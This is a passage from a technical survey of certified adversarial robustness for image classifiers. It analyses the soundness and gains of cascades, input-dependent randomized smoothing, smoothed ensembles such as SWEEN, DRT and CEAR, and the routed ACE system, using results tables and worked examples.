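| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | small | 46.43% | 56.65% | 11.51% | 50.13% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | large | 52.65% | 64.87% | 10.47% | 58.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | small | 20.58% | 28.32% | 16.00% | 23.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | large | 16.04% | 20.83% | 17.67% | 17.15% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | small | 46.05% | 49.89% | 3.61% | 49.27% |
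| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | large | 50.26% | 58.72% | 2.70% | 57.17% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | residual | 51.65% | 58.65% | 3.41% | 56.68% |

The attack broke some certificates in every cascade, so the flaw also occurs outside constructed examples. On MNIST at ℓ∞ radius 0.1, a claimed certified accuracy of 96.33% fell to 11.17% under attack. The first network alone would have been far safer. Some of the attack's successes may depend on the last member answering without a certificate, where the original algorithm would have refused to answer. The table combines both kinds of failure into one success rate.

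Mangal and colleagues go further and write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is "almost always lower" than the certified accuracy of its best member. Their table doesn't support this. The cascade's accuracy is lower in 7 of the 15 rows, all on MNIST, and in one of those by only 0.06 points. It is higher in all seven CIFAR-10 rows. With the large network at 2/255, for example, the cascade's claimed 64.87% fell to 58.15% under attack, still above the 52.65% certified for the best member.

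The seven MNIST rows prove that those cascades are less robust than their best member, because an upper bound on the cascade's robust accuracy lies below a lower bound on the member's. On CIFAR-10, the bounds don't show whether the cascades are more or less robust than their best members. A stronger attack might push the large cascade below 52.65%, and the best member's true robust accuracy could be well above that figure, since its clean accuracy is 67.70%. Mangal and colleagues couldn't test the cascade of residual networks behind the original headline result at 2/255, because the public release contains only one of its members.

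The cascade rule is still unsound when the members are trained independently, rather than on the inputs that earlier members failed to certify. Mangal and colleagues also applied it to the three independent CIFAR-10 networks from their voting experiment at ℓ∞ radius 2/255. It gave a certified accuracy of 55.49%, about nine points above the best member, but those extra points are unproven.

### What theory does promise for cascades

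Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, prove that cascades can work under strong assumptions. They start from a learning algorithm whose networks rarely misclassify clean inputs but are robust on only a small share β of them. Like Wong and colleagues, they train each new network on the inputs where all earlier ones fail to be robust, and answer with the first network whose prediction is constant within the radius around the input it receives.

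The proof requires each network to be robust on that share β at twice the attacker's radius. Suppose the attacker moves x to x′, a distance of up to ε. To answer at x′, a network has to be constant within ε of x′, a region that can reach as far as 2ε from x. A network that is constant within 2ε of x can therefore answer wherever the attacker moves the input. Blum and colleagues show that this stronger requirement is necessary in general. They construct a problem in which a learner makes no mistakes on clean inputs and is robust at radius ε on half of them, but no algorithm can learn a classifier that is robust on most of them.

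If each of T networks is wrong on at most a share η of the clean inputs left for it, the share of inputs on which an attacker can cause an error is at most

η/β + (1 − β)^T.

The first term covers inputs on which some network that might answer is wrong even without an attack. The second covers inputs on which no network is robust, and it shrinks with every network added. For a target error of 10% with β = 0.1, the theorem requires 30 networks, each wrong on at most 0.5% of the inputs it receives. This is hard to achieve because each network receives only the inputs on which every earlier network was not robust. The single residual network that Wong and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was wrong on 31.72% of ordinary test images.

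The theorem and the counterexample are consistent. Blum and colleagues bound the error over the whole distribution of inputs, and they don't claim that any particular answer is certified. In the counterexample, the first member already misclassifies the original input, which their assumptions make rare but don't rule out. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless mention Blum and colleagues' work together with the 2018 cascades when they say that cascade certificates are unsound. Blum and colleagues seem not to have published a reply. A later thesis, *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023), repeats the boosting result.

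The doubled radius also suggests a sound rule for single inputs. One member must be certified at x for radius 2ε, and every earlier member must return the same class at x, with or without a certificate. At any point within ε of x, an earlier member can then be certified only for that class. If no earlier member is certified there, the member with the doubled radius answers with the same class. This requires a certifier that succeeds for ε at every point within ε of x whenever it succeeds for 2ε at x. Certificates that divide the margin by a Lipschitz constant have this property. The rule is much stricter than the original because it requires a larger radius and agreement among the earlier members.

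### Choosing the noise level for each input

The same error can arise with a single network. In randomized smoothing, the noise level σ is normally the same for every input, although inputs far from the decision boundary could tolerate more noise and inputs close to it need less. In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) therefore chose σ separately for each input, starting from a common value and adjusting it by gradient ascent to maximise the radius in the usual formula. With existing networks, this raised the certified accuracy of the best baseline at ℓ2 radius 0.5 by 5.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.8% on ImageNet.

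The usual formula, however, assumes that σ is fixed. If the method picks σ = 0.5 at x, the radius is valid for the smoothed classifier that uses σ = 0.5 at every input. At a nearby x′, the method may pick σ = 0.4, which gives a different smoothed classifier that the certificate at x doesn't cover. In effect, each value of σ is a member of an infinite ensemble, and the optimisation selects which member's prediction to use.

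Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge this and propose fixing it with a memory, which ensures that overlapping certified regions never have different answers. The system stores each input it has classified, along with the answer and the certified region. If a new input falls inside a stored region but would get a different answer, the system returns the stored answer and trims the new region to fit inside the old one. If the new input lies outside a stored region with a different answer but its own region overlaps it, the system shrinks the new region until they no longer overlap.

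No such conflict appeared in the experiments, so the memory left every radius unchanged. This is weak evidence that the original certificates were safe, because the experiments compared ordinary test images, which are usually far apart, whereas an attacker would search inside the ball around one image. The memory also makes answers depend on the order of the queries. If an attacker submits a misclassified x′ first, its answer can be stored, and a later user who submits the unaltered x may receive that answer if x lies inside the stored region.

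Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how much σ can vary before the proof breaks down. Let σ₀ be the noise level at x and σ₁ a smaller one at x′, let pA be the probability of the top class at x, and let N be the number of input values. They prove that no certificate based on pA alone can extend from x to x′ if

σ₁/σ₀ < √(1 − 2√(−ln(1 − pA)/N)).

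The distance between x and x′ doesn't appear in this condition, so the certificate fails even if they are almost identical. This happens because the length of the noise hardly varies in high dimensions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. If σ falls by 5%, the typical length drops to about 26.3, and the two ranges of lengths barely overlap. A base classifier could perform well at one noise level and badly at the other, and the votes at x would not show the difference.

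Súkeník and colleagues also give a slightly sharper limit on σ₁/σ₀, below which no certificate is possible. For pA = 0.999, this limit is 0.908 on MNIST, 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and 0.994 on ImageNet. With the same pA and a constant σ of 0.5, the ordinary certificate has a radius of about 1.5. With a varying σ, certifying a radius of 1 on CIFAR-10 first requires proving that no input within that distance uses a noise level more than 4.7% lower than the one at x. In practice, σ has to vary even less, because these limits apply at distance zero and the condition becomes stricter as x′ moves away from x.

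Súkeník and colleagues choose σ with a function whose logarithm provably changes by at most a small constant times the distance moved. The certifier can then allow for the worst σ at each distance and still issue a valid radius. They also cite a 2021 method by Wang and colleagues that keeps σ constant within regions of the input space, so the ordinary formula applies as long as the ball stays inside one region. When Súkeník and colleagues tested a slowly varying σ on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, it reduced some of the problems of a constant σ, but they conclude that the design still needs improvement.

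## Why do ensembles help randomized smoothing, and by how much?

Randomized smoothing works with any base classifier, including an ensemble that combines its members by a fixed rule. Every member scores each noisy copy of a picture, and the class with the highest average score gets one vote for that copy. The usual procedure then computes the radius σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the winning class's share of the votes, exactly as for a single network, so the members don't need their own certificates.

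Smoothing also lets a different member answer each noisy copy of the input without invalidating the certificate. The votes come from the whole system, so the certificate covers the choice of member, unlike in a cascade. *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (Yang, Li et al., 2021) tested a rule that answers each copy with the member whose margin is largest. In its experiments, this rule did about as well as averaging.

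### How averaging reduces the effect of noise

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller et al., 2022) attributes the benefit of averaging networks to lower variance in the margin. Noise makes a network's margin over a rival class fluctuate, and the network loses a vote whenever the margin falls below zero. If the networks' margins fluctuate differently, their average fluctuates less.

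Let each of k members have a margin with mean m and standard deviation s under noise, and let the correlation between any two members' margins be z. The sum of the margins has variance ks² + k(k − 1)zs². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

s² · (1 + z(k − 1))/k.

The mean margin is still m. If the margins are normally distributed and there is only one rival class, a single member gets a share Φ(m/s) of the votes. Its certified radius is therefore σm/s, and averaging divides this radius by the square root of the variance factor.

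With m = 1 and s = 1, a single network has a vote share of 84.1% and a radius of σ. With ten members and z = 0.5, the variance factor is 0.55, so the standard deviation falls to 0.74, the vote share rises to 91.1%, and the radius grows to about 1.35σ. Adding more members brings the variance factor closer to z, so the radius stays below σ/√0.5, or about 1.41σ.

Averaging doesn't correct an error that the members share. If the mean margin is −1, the correct class wins 15.9% of the votes with one network and 8.9% with ten, so the ensemble certifies the wrong class at a larger radius than the single network does.

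The example assumes normally distributed margins, a single rival, and members with the same mean, standard deviation and pairwise correlation. Horváth and colleagues also use Chebyshev's inequality to derive a lower bound on pA that holds for any distribution and several rivals. This bound rises as the variance falls, but it is weak. For the ten members above, it is only 0.45, which is too low to certify any radius.

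To test the model, Horváth and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-20, a small residual network, on noisy CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.25, changing only the random seed. In the model, each network's scores are the sum of its output on the clean image, which varies with the seed, and the change caused by noise. The seed-dependent part was almost uncorrelated between networks, but the noise-dependent part had a correlation of about 0.82. The measured distributions matched the model very well at σ = 0.25 but less closely at σ = 1.0, because the networks' response to such large perturbations is no longer close to linear.

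At a correlation of 0.82, the formula predicts that ten members would increase the radius by 9%, and that no number of members could increase it by more than about 10%. But the ensemble of 50 networks raised the average certified radius (ACR) from 0.434 to 0.517, or by 19%. The noise term in the simple formula therefore explains only about half of the gain.

Horváth and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to the seed-dependent part, which they also treat as variance. But a certificate applies to particular trained networks, whose seeds are the same for every noisy copy. The seed shifts each member's mean margin on a given image, and averaging brings the ensemble's margin close to the typical value. If there were only one rival class, averaging would help networks with low margins about as much as it hurt those with high margins. With several rivals, it can help more if the members have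 different runners-up, as Petrov and colleagues showed for averages of Lipschitz networks. This probably explains much of the remaining gain, though the experiments don't isolate it.

The formula is better at predicting how the gain grows with the number of members. For any z, k members achieve (k − 1)/k of the largest possible variance reduction, and the measured ACR gains follow this fraction closely.

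| Members | Share of possible variance reduction | ACR | Share of the 50-member gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0% | 0.434 | 0% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.486 | 63% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.500 | 80% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.510 | 92% |
| 50 | 98% | 0.517 | 100% |

### Results, and a fair comparison of cost

In their main experiments, Horváth and colleagues used ResNet-110, a deeper network of the same family, for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They certified 500 test images from each dataset, using 100,000 noisy copies per image. They trained some networks only on noisy images and others with Consistency, which also rewards similar predictions across noisy copies, or SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training. Clean accuracy in the table is the smoothed classifier's accuracy at radius 0.

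| Data and σ | Training | Members | ACR, single network | ACR, ensemble | Clean accuracy, single → ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | noise only | 10 | 0.535 | 0.648 | 65.8% → 69.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | Consistency | 10 | 0.708 | 0.756 | 63.2% → 65.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 52.6% → 52.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 10 | 0.844 | 0.855 | 45.4% → 44.8% |
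| ImageNet, 1.0 | noise only | 3 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 43.6% → 43.8% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | Consistency | 3 | 1.022 | 1.108 | 43.2% → 44.6% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | SmoothAdv | 3 | 1.011 | 1.065 | 40.6% → 38.6% |

According to the abstract, ensembles improve ACR by 5% to 21% over their strongest member. The 21% comes from the first row, while the SmoothAdv ensembles on CIFAR-10 improved by only 3.3% and 1.3%. On CIFAR-10, the networks with the weakest training gained most, probably because better training already makes a network's predictions steadier under noise. Ensembles also help more at larger radii. In the first row, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%, while clean accuracy rose by only 3.2 points.

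These gains are too large to be explained by lucky random seeds, at least for networks trained only on noise. Across the 50 ResNet-20 networks, the mean ACR was 0.435 with a standard deviation of 0.005. Ten ensembles of five networks had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.003.

Ensemble members can share one classifier and differ only in their denoisers, networks that try to remove the noise before classification. Horváth and colleagues also combined four denoisers with one ordinary ResNet-110, trained without noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, the ACR rose from 0.378 with the best single denoiser to 0.445 with all four, while clean accuracy fell from 76.4% to 75.2%. Sharing the classifier avoids training several, but each noisy copy still has to pass through every denoiser.

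Ten members need ten times as many network evaluations as one, so a single network could use the same compute to process ten times as many noisy copies. For networks trained only on noise, the ensemble still has a clearly higher ACR. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, using a million copies raises the single network's ACR only from 0.535 to 0.552, compared with 0.648 for the ensemble. With Consistency training, however, the single network's ACR rises from 0.708 to 0.752, nearly matching the ensemble's 0.756.

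The extra copies mainly raise the largest radius that a unanimous vote can certify, here from about 1.9 with 100,000 copies to about 2.2 with a million. With a million copies, the single Consistency network certifies 14.6% of images correctly at radius 2.0, where the ensemble with 100,000 copies certifies none. At radius 1.0, the ensemble is still ahead, with 38.6% against 36.4%. On ImageNet, a single Consistency network with three times as many copies reaches an ACR of 1.060, compared with 1.108 for three members. The extra copies alone account for almost half of the original gap.

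Comparing five ResNet-20 networks with one ResNet-110 is fairer still, because certifying the 500 CIFAR-10 images takes about 4.1 hours either way and the five small networks together have 79% as many parameters as the large one. They do take slightly longer to train (2.0 hours against 1.7 when trained with noise only).

| σ | Noise only: one ResNet-110 | Noise only: five ResNet-20 | Consistency: one ResNet-110 | Consistency: five ResNet-20 |
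| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.615 | 0.708 | 0.723 |
| 1.0 | 0.532 | 0.590 | 0.778 | 0.779 |

With equal compute, the ensemble's ACR is 11% to 15% higher than the single network's under noise-only training, but at most 2% higher under Consistency training. Even the noise-only result may overstate the benefit of ensembling, because the extra depth of ResNet-110 barely helps here. At σ = 0.5, a single ResNet-20 has an ACR of 0.534 and a single ResNet-110 has 0.535. A wider single network might do better, but these experiments don't include one.

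### Fewer noisy copies

Certifying 500 images with ten ResNet-110 networks takes 41.2 hours on one graphics card. Much of this work is unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether each image is robust at one preset radius r. The vote share then only has to exceed Φ(r/σ), and a small sample settles this for most images.

Horváth and colleagues therefore sample in stages. As in the ordinary procedure, a small first sample picks the candidate class. The first stage draws a modest number of new noisy copies and counts the votes for that class. If the lower confidence bound on pA is high enough, the image is certified and sampling stops. If the upper confidence bound is too low, the procedure gives up. Otherwise it discards the count and starts again with a larger sample. For r = σ = 0.25, the required vote share is 84.1%, which gives these thresholds:

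| Stage | New noisy copies | Certify with at least | Give up below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 880 votes | 795 votes |
| 2 | 10,000 | 8,538 votes | 8,270 votes |
| 3 | 125,000 | 105,607 votes | 105,607 votes |

An image with a true vote share of 95% will almost always pass the first stage, after 1,000 copies instead of 100,000.

Each check of the votes is another chance to issue a false certificate. To keep the total error probability within the permitted α, each of the s stages may use only α/s. Because this makes each test stricter, the last stage needs more copies than the ordinary procedure to reach the same maximum radius, about 20% more with four stages. A separate error probability, β, covers giving up too early, which can lose a valid certificate but can't create a false one.

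A second way to speed up certification works only for ensembles. Horváth and colleagues order the members by their accuracy under noise, and if the first K agree on a noisy copy, the ensemble averages only those K. This rule depends only on the noisy copy, so the ensemble is still one fixed base classifier and the certificate is sound. For ten Consistency networks at σ = 0.25, K = 5 gave the same ACR as the full ensemble (0.583) and was 1.6 times as fast. With K = 2, certification was 3.3 times as fast and the ACR was 0.576, still well above the 0.546 of a single network.

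With both staged sampling and early stopping when members agreed, the same ensemble needed 55 times fewer noisy copies at radius 0.25, and certification was 67 times as fast. The first 100 copies settled 84.8% of the images, and only 0.8% reached the last stage. Almost all of the speedup came from staged sampling, which was 68 times as fast on its own. At radius 0.75, staged sampling alone was only 5.8 times as fast, and adding early stopping raised this to 10 times. Certification at that radius requires a vote share of 99.87%, so even 1,000 unanimous votes are not enough.

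These savings make an ensemble practical, but it still takes longer to certify than a single network, which can also use staged sampling. At radius 0.25, the reported speed-ups imply about 37 minutes for the ensemble and 7 minutes for one network, with certified accuracies of 70.4% and 66.0%. At radius 0.75, the times are about 4.1 hours and 46 minutes, and the accuracies are 52.0% and 46.4%. The ensemble therefore takes about five times as long, for a gain of four to six percentage points. Each run also covers only one radius, so it can't be used to compute an ACR.

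### Learned weights

An ensemble might do better if it gave its stronger members more weight. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Smoothed Weighted Ensembling*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2020) learn these weights with a method called SWEEN. They freeze the trained members and choose weights that minimise the ensemble's classification loss on noisy images.

They point out, correctly, that smoothing and weighted averaging can be done in either order. Averaging the members' class probabilities on each noisy copy and then averaging over the noise gives the same result as smoothing each member first. But this can't explain why the ensemble does better. The one-sided radius formula is convex above a vote share of one half, so if the members' smoothed probabilities were simply averaged, the ensemble's radius for the correct class would be at most the weighted mean of the members' radii. Its ACR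 would then be no higher than the best member's. In the experiments, the ensemble instead averages the members' scores on each noisy copy, picks a class, and then counts the votes. Picking a class on each copy turns steadier margins into a larger share of the votes. In the earlier example, each member wins 84.1% of the votes, so their average vote share is also 84.1%, but the ensemble wins 91.1%.

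Liu and colleagues found gains similar to those of Horváth and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, an ensemble of eight ResNet-110 networks trained with noise augmentation alone had an ACR of 0.691, compared with 0.581 for the best member. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-50 networks reached 0.816, compared with 0.727. With MACER, a training method that directly maximises an estimate of the certified radius, an ensemble of three small networks had practically the same ACR as one ResNet-110 (0.727 against 0.726) and took 33.9 hours to train instead of 49.4. As with Consistency, ensembling helps less when the individual networks are better trained.

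The choice of weights seems to matter little. Horváth and colleagues compared equal and learned weights for ten ResNet-110 networks at σ = 0.25. Equal weights gave a slightly higher ACR with noise-only training (0.541 against 0.538) and with Consistency training (0.583 against 0.579). Weights may matter more when the members differ in quality. In the ImageNet ensemble of SmoothAdv networks, for example, one member classified only 32.0% of clean images correctly, and the equal-weight ensemble had lower clean accuracy than its best member.

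Horváth and colleagues don't compare their results with SWEEN's because they argue that SWEEN doesn't account for sampling confidence and multiple testing, and so doesn't certify individual inputs. But Liu and colleagues report using the standard procedure of Cohen and colleagues, with 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.1%. The weights are fixed before the procedure draws any noise, so these certificates seem as valid as those for a single network. SWEEN can also stop evaluating members early, but that decision depends only on the noisy copy, so the certificate covers it too. Liu and colleagues fitted the weights on what they call the "evaluation set". If it included test images, the results are too optimistic, though with at most eight weights the effect should be small.

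### Diversity without disagreement

The variance formula favours members with a low correlation z, but an ensemble also needs its members to agree on the correct class. When they don't, few certificates remain, as in Mangal and colleagues' votes among networks trained in sequence. The members should therefore all have large margins for the correct class, but the noise that lowers those margins should differ from member to member.

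Yang and colleagues make this precise using gradients. For an ensemble whose weights add up to 1, let m be the average margin over a rival, g the average gradient of that margin, and β a limit on how fast the gradient of any member's class score can change with distance. The ensemble is robust at radius r if, for every rival,

‖g‖ ≤ m/r − βr.

If the ensemble is robust, then ‖g‖ ≤ m/r + βr. The paper describes large margins and diverse gradients as sufficient and necessary for robustness, but the sufficient and necessary conditions are different. The sufficient condition's upper bound on ‖g‖ is lower by 2βr, and when ‖g‖ falls between the two bounds, the ensemble may or may not be robust.

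When β is zero, the margin is linear, the gap disappears, and the first condition gives a radius of m/‖g‖. The variance argument gives the same radius, because noise with standard deviation σ gives a linear margin a standard deviation of σ‖g‖, so the smoothed radius is σm/(σ‖g‖) = m/‖g‖. When the members' gradients have equal length, z is the cosine of the angle between them. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, which lowers the variance without reducing the mean margin.

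Yang and colleagues derive diversity-regularised training (DRT) from this. DRT adds two terms to the training loss for each pair of members. The first penalises the length of the sum of their margin gradients, which encourages short gradients that point in different directions. The second rewards large margins. Both terms apply only when the two members classify the noisy training image correctly, so DRT never rewards them for giving different answers.

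The theorem doesn't cover the larger radii at which DRT helps most. Yang and colleagues prove that β can be set to 2/σ² for members smoothed with Gaussian noise. Margins between probabilities are at most 1, so the sufficient condition can't hold at radii above σ/√2, about 0.71σ, even if the average gradient is zero. In the experiments, σ was at most 1.0, but the reported radii go up to 2.0 on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on ImageNet. The theorem therefore only motivates DRT, and the certificates come from ordinary smoothing.

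The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ensembles of three ResNet-110 networks. At each radius, Yang and colleagues report the best result among several noise levels.

| Training | Model | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only | Single network | 78.9% | 47.4% | 23.1% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| Noise only | Plain average | 80.8% | 53.6% | 29.2% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
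| Noise only | Average with DRT | 81.5% | 57.9% | 34.2% | 24.9% | 16.4% |
| SmoothAdv | Single network | 68.9% | 54.4% | 34.8% | 21.9% | 15.7% |
| SmoothAdv | Plain average | 71.8% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 24.2% | 16.0% |
| SmoothAdv | Average with DRT | 72.6% | 60.2% | 39.5% | 30.3% | 20.3% |

In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, plain averaging raised certified accuracy by more than two points in 10 of 18 comparisons (nine radii for each of two training methods), and by as much as 6.2 points, although they call its gains negligible and usually below 2%. DRT raised certified accuracy by as much as about ten points more.

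Part of DRT's advantage over a single network may reflect a weak baseline. Horváth and colleagues' single SmoothAdv networks have certified accuracies of 37.2%, 28.0% and 19.4% at radii 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, using the better of σ = 0.5 and σ = 1.0 at each radius. DRT's three-member ensemble is only one to two points better. The two papers tuned SmoothAdv differently, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that training one network carefully can give most of the benefit at large radii.

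On ImageNet, DRT lowers clean accuracy but raises certified accuracy at large radii, whereas on CIFAR-10 its diverse gradients improved both. With noise-only training, the plain average on ImageNet has a clean accuracy of 58.2% and a certified accuracy of 14.4% at radius 3.0. With DRT, these figures are 52.2% and 18.4%, which puts the ensemble's clean accuracy below the 57.2% of a single ordinary smoothed network.

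### CEAR

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains each of five members with a different noise level to make them more diverse. The members learn from a teacher network's class probabilities, softened to a different degree for each member, instead of the usual labels. One version weights members by their certified accuracy, while another uses the geometric median, which limits the influence of a few outlying members.

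CEAR outperforms the paper's own versions of SWEEN and single-network smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. On TinyImageNet at radius 0.5 and σ = 0.25, weighted CEAR has a certified accuracy of 17%, compared with 9% for both baselines. But the CIFAR-10 baselines are much weaker than in earlier papers. All rows below are for ResNet-110 at σ = 1.0, and the earlier papers' networks were trained only with noise augmentation.

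| Source | Model | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sadig and colleagues | Single network | 42% | 11% | 1% |
| Sadig and colleagues | SWEEN, five members | 43% | 16% | 4% |
| Sadig and colleagues | CEAR, weighted, five members | 47% | 20% | 8% |
| Liu and colleagues | Single network | 51.4% | 24.6% | 6.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | SWEEN, eight members | 54.1% | 27.6% | 9.2% |
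| Horváth and colleagues | Single network | 48.0% | 22.0% | 9.0% |
| Horváth and colleagues | Average, ten members | 49.4% | 24.8% | 11.2% |

At radius 1.0, CEAR's ensemble of five networks does worse than a single network in either earlier paper. The results therefore don't show an improvement over older methods on CIFAR-10, though CEAR's training might still help networks that start from a stronger baseline.

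In tests by Sadig and colleagues, CEAR took about as long to run as SWEEN, but about five times as long as plain smoothing. On 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, weighted CEAR took 162 seconds, SWEEN 164 and the single network 33. These times can't include the usual certification with 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took Horváth and colleagues about four hours for 500 images and one network. Sadig and colleagues don't state how many copies they used for certification, or the value of α.

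At least one of its results must also be wrong. On TinyImageNet at σ = 0.25, the single network's certified accuracy rises from 7% at radius 0.4 to 9% at radius 0.5, even though any image certified at 0.5 is also certified at 0.4. Weighted CEAR's certified accuracy of 5% on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 and radius 2.0 is doubtful too, because the largest radius that can be certified with 100,000 copies and α = 0.1% is about 1.9.

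Sadig and colleagues also certify a different classifier from the one they describe for use. In use, each member adds its own random noise to the input, with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.03 on CIFAR-10, and the ensemble combines the predictions. The certification algorithm instead gives all members the same noisy copy of the input, with σ between 0.25 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and takes a majority vote over many such copies. The certified radius applies only to that vote. To get the guarantee, a user would have to predict by the same vote, which in the standard procedure takes about 100 noisy copies per picture, each evaluated by all five members.

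## How can a router be certified together with the network it selects?

A routed system doesn't combine the answers of several models but picks one network for each picture. Müller, Balunovic and Vechev (2021), in *Certify or Predict*, built such a system, called ACE, from three parts. The core network is an accurate image classifier without certificates, the certification network is a smaller classifier trained to earn them, and the router S looks at the input and returns 1 or 0. The answer of the whole system is

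ACE(x) = S(x) · Fcert(x) + (1 − S(x)) · Fcore(x),

where Fcert(x) and Fcore(x) are the classes that the certification network and the core network return. Because S(x) is always 0 or 1, the formula never mixes the two answers. It returns one of them unchanged. The core network can be any existing classifier, and adding the other two parts doesn't require retraining it.

### What the proof has to cover

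As with a cascade, the proof has to cover both the router's choice of network and that network's answer. The requirements for a certificate depend on what one can prove about the router over the whole perturbation ball.

| Router's choice within the ball | Proof needed for a certificate |
| --- | --- |
| Provably always the certification network | The certification network's answer is constant |
| Provably always the core network | The core network's answer is constant |
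| Possibly either | Both answers are constant, and they are the same class |

If the router provably selects the same network everywhere in the ball, only that network needs a certificate, because the other never answers there. A certificate for the certification network therefore doesn't help when the router always selects the core network. If the router could select either, it isn't enough that the two networks agree on the original image, because a single perturbation might both switch the router to the core network and change that network's answer.

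A small example shows how the two proofs combine. Suppose the router computes one score and selects the certification network when the score is positive. The picture has two pixel values, x₁ and x₂, which start at zero and can each change by up to 0.1. Let the router's score be

0.7 + 2x₁ − 2x₂.

Each pixel can move the score by 0.2, so the score stays within [0.3, 1.1]. Because this range is entirely positive, the router always selects the certification network. If bound propagation also shows that this network scores its predicted class at least 0.2 above every other class throughout the ball, the system is certified at radius 0.1.

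If the router's score is instead 0.5 + 3x₁ − 3x₂, with the same certification network, its range becomes [−0.1, 1.1]. On the original picture, the score is 0.5, so the router makes the same choice and the system gives the same answer as before. But at x₁ = −0.1 and x₂ = 0.1, the score is −0.1, and the core network answers instead. The system loses its certificate at radius 0.1, although the certification network is still robust there.

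If the router's score for an input is 0.5 and changing each pixel by up to r lowers that score by at most 6r, the score stays positive, and the router's choice stays the same, for any r below 0.5/6, or about 0.083. When only the certification network can supply certificates, the system's certified radius is the smaller of the router's radius and the certification network's.

Strictly, the core network would only need to return the right class for inputs where the router selects that network. In the example, these inputs form one corner of the square of possible inputs, about 1.4% of its area. A proof for that corner would be easier than one for the whole ball, but it would still require analyzing the core network.

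An attacker may be unable to switch networks even when the computed range is [−0.1, 1.1]. Suppose two units inside the router, h₁ and h₂, both equal x₁, and the score is 0.5 + 4h₁ − 2h₂. The score simplifies to 0.5 + 2x₁, so its true range is [0.3, 0.7]. Interval arithmetic treats h₁ and h₂ as independent and again returns [−0.1, 1.1]. A zonotope preserves the relation between them by writing each number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns. Here the multiples of x₁ partly cancel, so the zonotope gives the exact range and the system can be certified. The code for ACE, published as eth-sri's *ACE*, can use either intervals or zonotopes, depending on how the networks were trained.

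### Why the core network stays uncertified

By default, the published code tries to certify the core network too, but eth-sri recommends switching this off. The core networks had no certified training and are typically much larger than the certification networks, so certifying them is "usually neither feasible nor successful".

Complete verifiers are too slow for networks of that size, and the bounds from faster methods are far too loose. If intervals tripled in width at every layer, an input range of ±2/255 would grow to about ±463 after ten layers, too wide to certify a prediction with any realistic margin. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) explains that the procedures with the best certified accuracy rely on certified training to make their efficient checks succeed. Training the core network that way would sacrifice the accuracy for which it was chosen.

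The published instructions use the code's adversarial training mode for the core network. But a network that is hard to fool isn't necessarily certifiable, and Mao and colleagues found this even for a network with only seven layers.

Without core certificates, only the first row of the table can lead to a certificate. An input counts towards the system's certified accuracy only if the certification network is correct and certified on it and the router provably selects that network. The system's certified accuracy therefore can't exceed the certification network's own or the share of inputs on which the router's choice is certified, and it may be well below both. If the certification network has a certified accuracy of 50% and the router provably selects it on 50% of inputs, the system's certified accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, depending on how much the two sets of inputs overlap.

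*Certify or Predict* describes ACE as boosting the certified robustness of any deep network. This is true of the combined system, but the core network becomes no more robust. All the certificates are for images that the core network doesn't classify.

### What a good router could achieve

Clean accuracy has no ceiling like the one on certified accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 test inputs, the core network classifies 95 correctly, while the certification network classifies 75 correctly and certifies 50 of those. The table shows the accuracies of four routers, assuming that each router's choices are certified.

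| Inputs sent to the certification network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95% | 0% |
| All | 75% | 50% |
| Half of them, regardless of difficulty | about 85% | about 25% |
| Exactly the 50 that it certifies correctly | at least 95% | 50% |

The last router loses no accuracy, because the certification network is right on all 50 inputs it receives. Clean accuracy could even be above 95%, if some of the core network's five mistakes are among those inputs. Below the ceiling, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy therefore comes from the router's errors, not from the design itself. The system loses clean accuracy when the router sends the certification network a picture which that network gets wrong and the core network would have got right, and it loses a certificate when the router sends a certifiable picture to the core network.

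A real router also has to be robust, and inputs on which it isn't can have the drawbacks of both networks. In the interval example, the score of 0.5 sends the picture to the certification network, but the range of [−0.1, 1.1] means that this choice is not provably robust. The user gets the less accurate network's answer without a certificate.

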